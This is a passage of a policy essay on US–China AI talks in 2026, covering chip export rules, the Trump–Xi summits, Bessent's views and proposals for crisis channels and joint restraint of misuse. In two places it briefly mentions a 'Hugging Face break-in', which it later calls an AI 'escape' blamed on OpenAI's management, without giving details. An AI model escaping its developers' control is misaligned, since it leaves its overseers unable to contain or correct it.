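Chinese leaders have asked for AI safety but not slower development. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should "jointly develop and govern" AI and discuss rules that could apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He wanted AI to stay under human control and benefit everyone. This is weaker evidence of unwillingness to slow down than Trump's open refusal, because Beijing might still accept an equal slowdown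 by both countries. But it has not publicly proposed one, and Chinese commentators expect American pressure to make Chinese companies more self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026).

Bessent has put the responsibility for slowing down on companies. Speaking about the Hugging Face break-in, he blamed OpenAI's management and said that laboratories could slow their research whenever they liked. Some American politicians want the government to act instead. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

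Washington has meanwhile tried to slow China's progress in AI. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips. The new rule also covers chips in overseas data centres, which Chinese companies had been able to rent. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remains the best that Chinese companies can buy with a licence. Trump said after the summit that he would accept selling China no chips, though he conceded that China would then make its own.

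China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi still gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, saw the welcome as an attempt to stop further controls by bypassing Trump's officials and appealing to him directly.

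Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Better AI can help defenders find and repair software flaws. But a government that relies on its lead for security has less reason to share defensive methods with its rival, even when both are trying to stop the same hackers.

### Whether the talks are worth much

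Sceptics can point to how little the governments have written down. KJZZ concluded that Trump's Asian trip had produced agreements to keep talking more than concrete changes. In the summer, Asia Times reported that some Chinese commentators think Washington asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and expect it to tighten its controls anyway. The November chip rule did tighten them, but it does not show why Washington wanted to talk.

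The relationship also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has about two years left in office, and his successor may not feel bound by a promise recorded only in an interview. The Soviet-American hotline survived changes of leader partly because it had a written agreement and a permanent staff.

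Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees signs that the two governments are now building something similar. He told CBS News that their emphasis on regular contact between officials, military talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

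This is a good argument for holding the meetings, even if they achieve little at first. An official who receives a warning is more likely to believe it if he has met the sender and they have practised together. But the benefit depends on what the officials do when they meet. They could agree on a list of incidents, exchange the names of duty officers and send a test message, none of which would reveal how to build a better model. If the governments have not done these things after several rounds, the sceptics' view will look much stronger.

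Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argues that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods would be a natural place to begin. Agreeing on requirements would be harder, because Washington relies mainly on voluntary commitments while Beijing already reviews some services before release (see "Why preventing domestic misuse can suit both sides").

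### Evidence of restraint on misuse

The diplomatic record suggests that two powers can hold narrow talks on AI while they race. The Treasury leads the American side of the AI dialogue and wrote the November chip rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China objected to the rule but still went ahead with the summit.

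The record is weaker evidence about whether governments trust their own countries' AI. Trump's reason for racing was that America was ahead, and he did not say that American AI was reliable. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" but said that people had to watch it. Bessent's response to the Hugging Face break-in may be more revealing. He blamed OpenAI's managers, treating the escape as a failure that better management could have prevented. A government that blames accidents on management can keep trusting its country's AI after each one.

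The United States and China each limited some powerful models in 2026, but without a protocol and partly for reasons of their own, so it is unclear whether they have restrained misuse together. A fall in AI-aided crime would not show that the talks had worked, just as the fall in Chinese hacking after 2015 did not show how much the Obama–Xi understanding had achieved.

Their cooperation on drugs gives a better idea of what to look for, because outsiders can check whether a chemical is on a control list or whether police have made an arrest. In September the United States welcomed China's decision to control exports of two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, and both governments noted recent arrests, CBS News reported. Xi said in Shenzhen that joint work against telephone and online fraud had also brought results.

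With AI, comparable evidence would be an auditor's report that developers in both countries were checking who used their biology models. Stronger evidence would be a case in which an American company warned of a terrorist group and a Chinese developer then cut off an account it had not suspected. Without the warning, the developer would not have known about the group.
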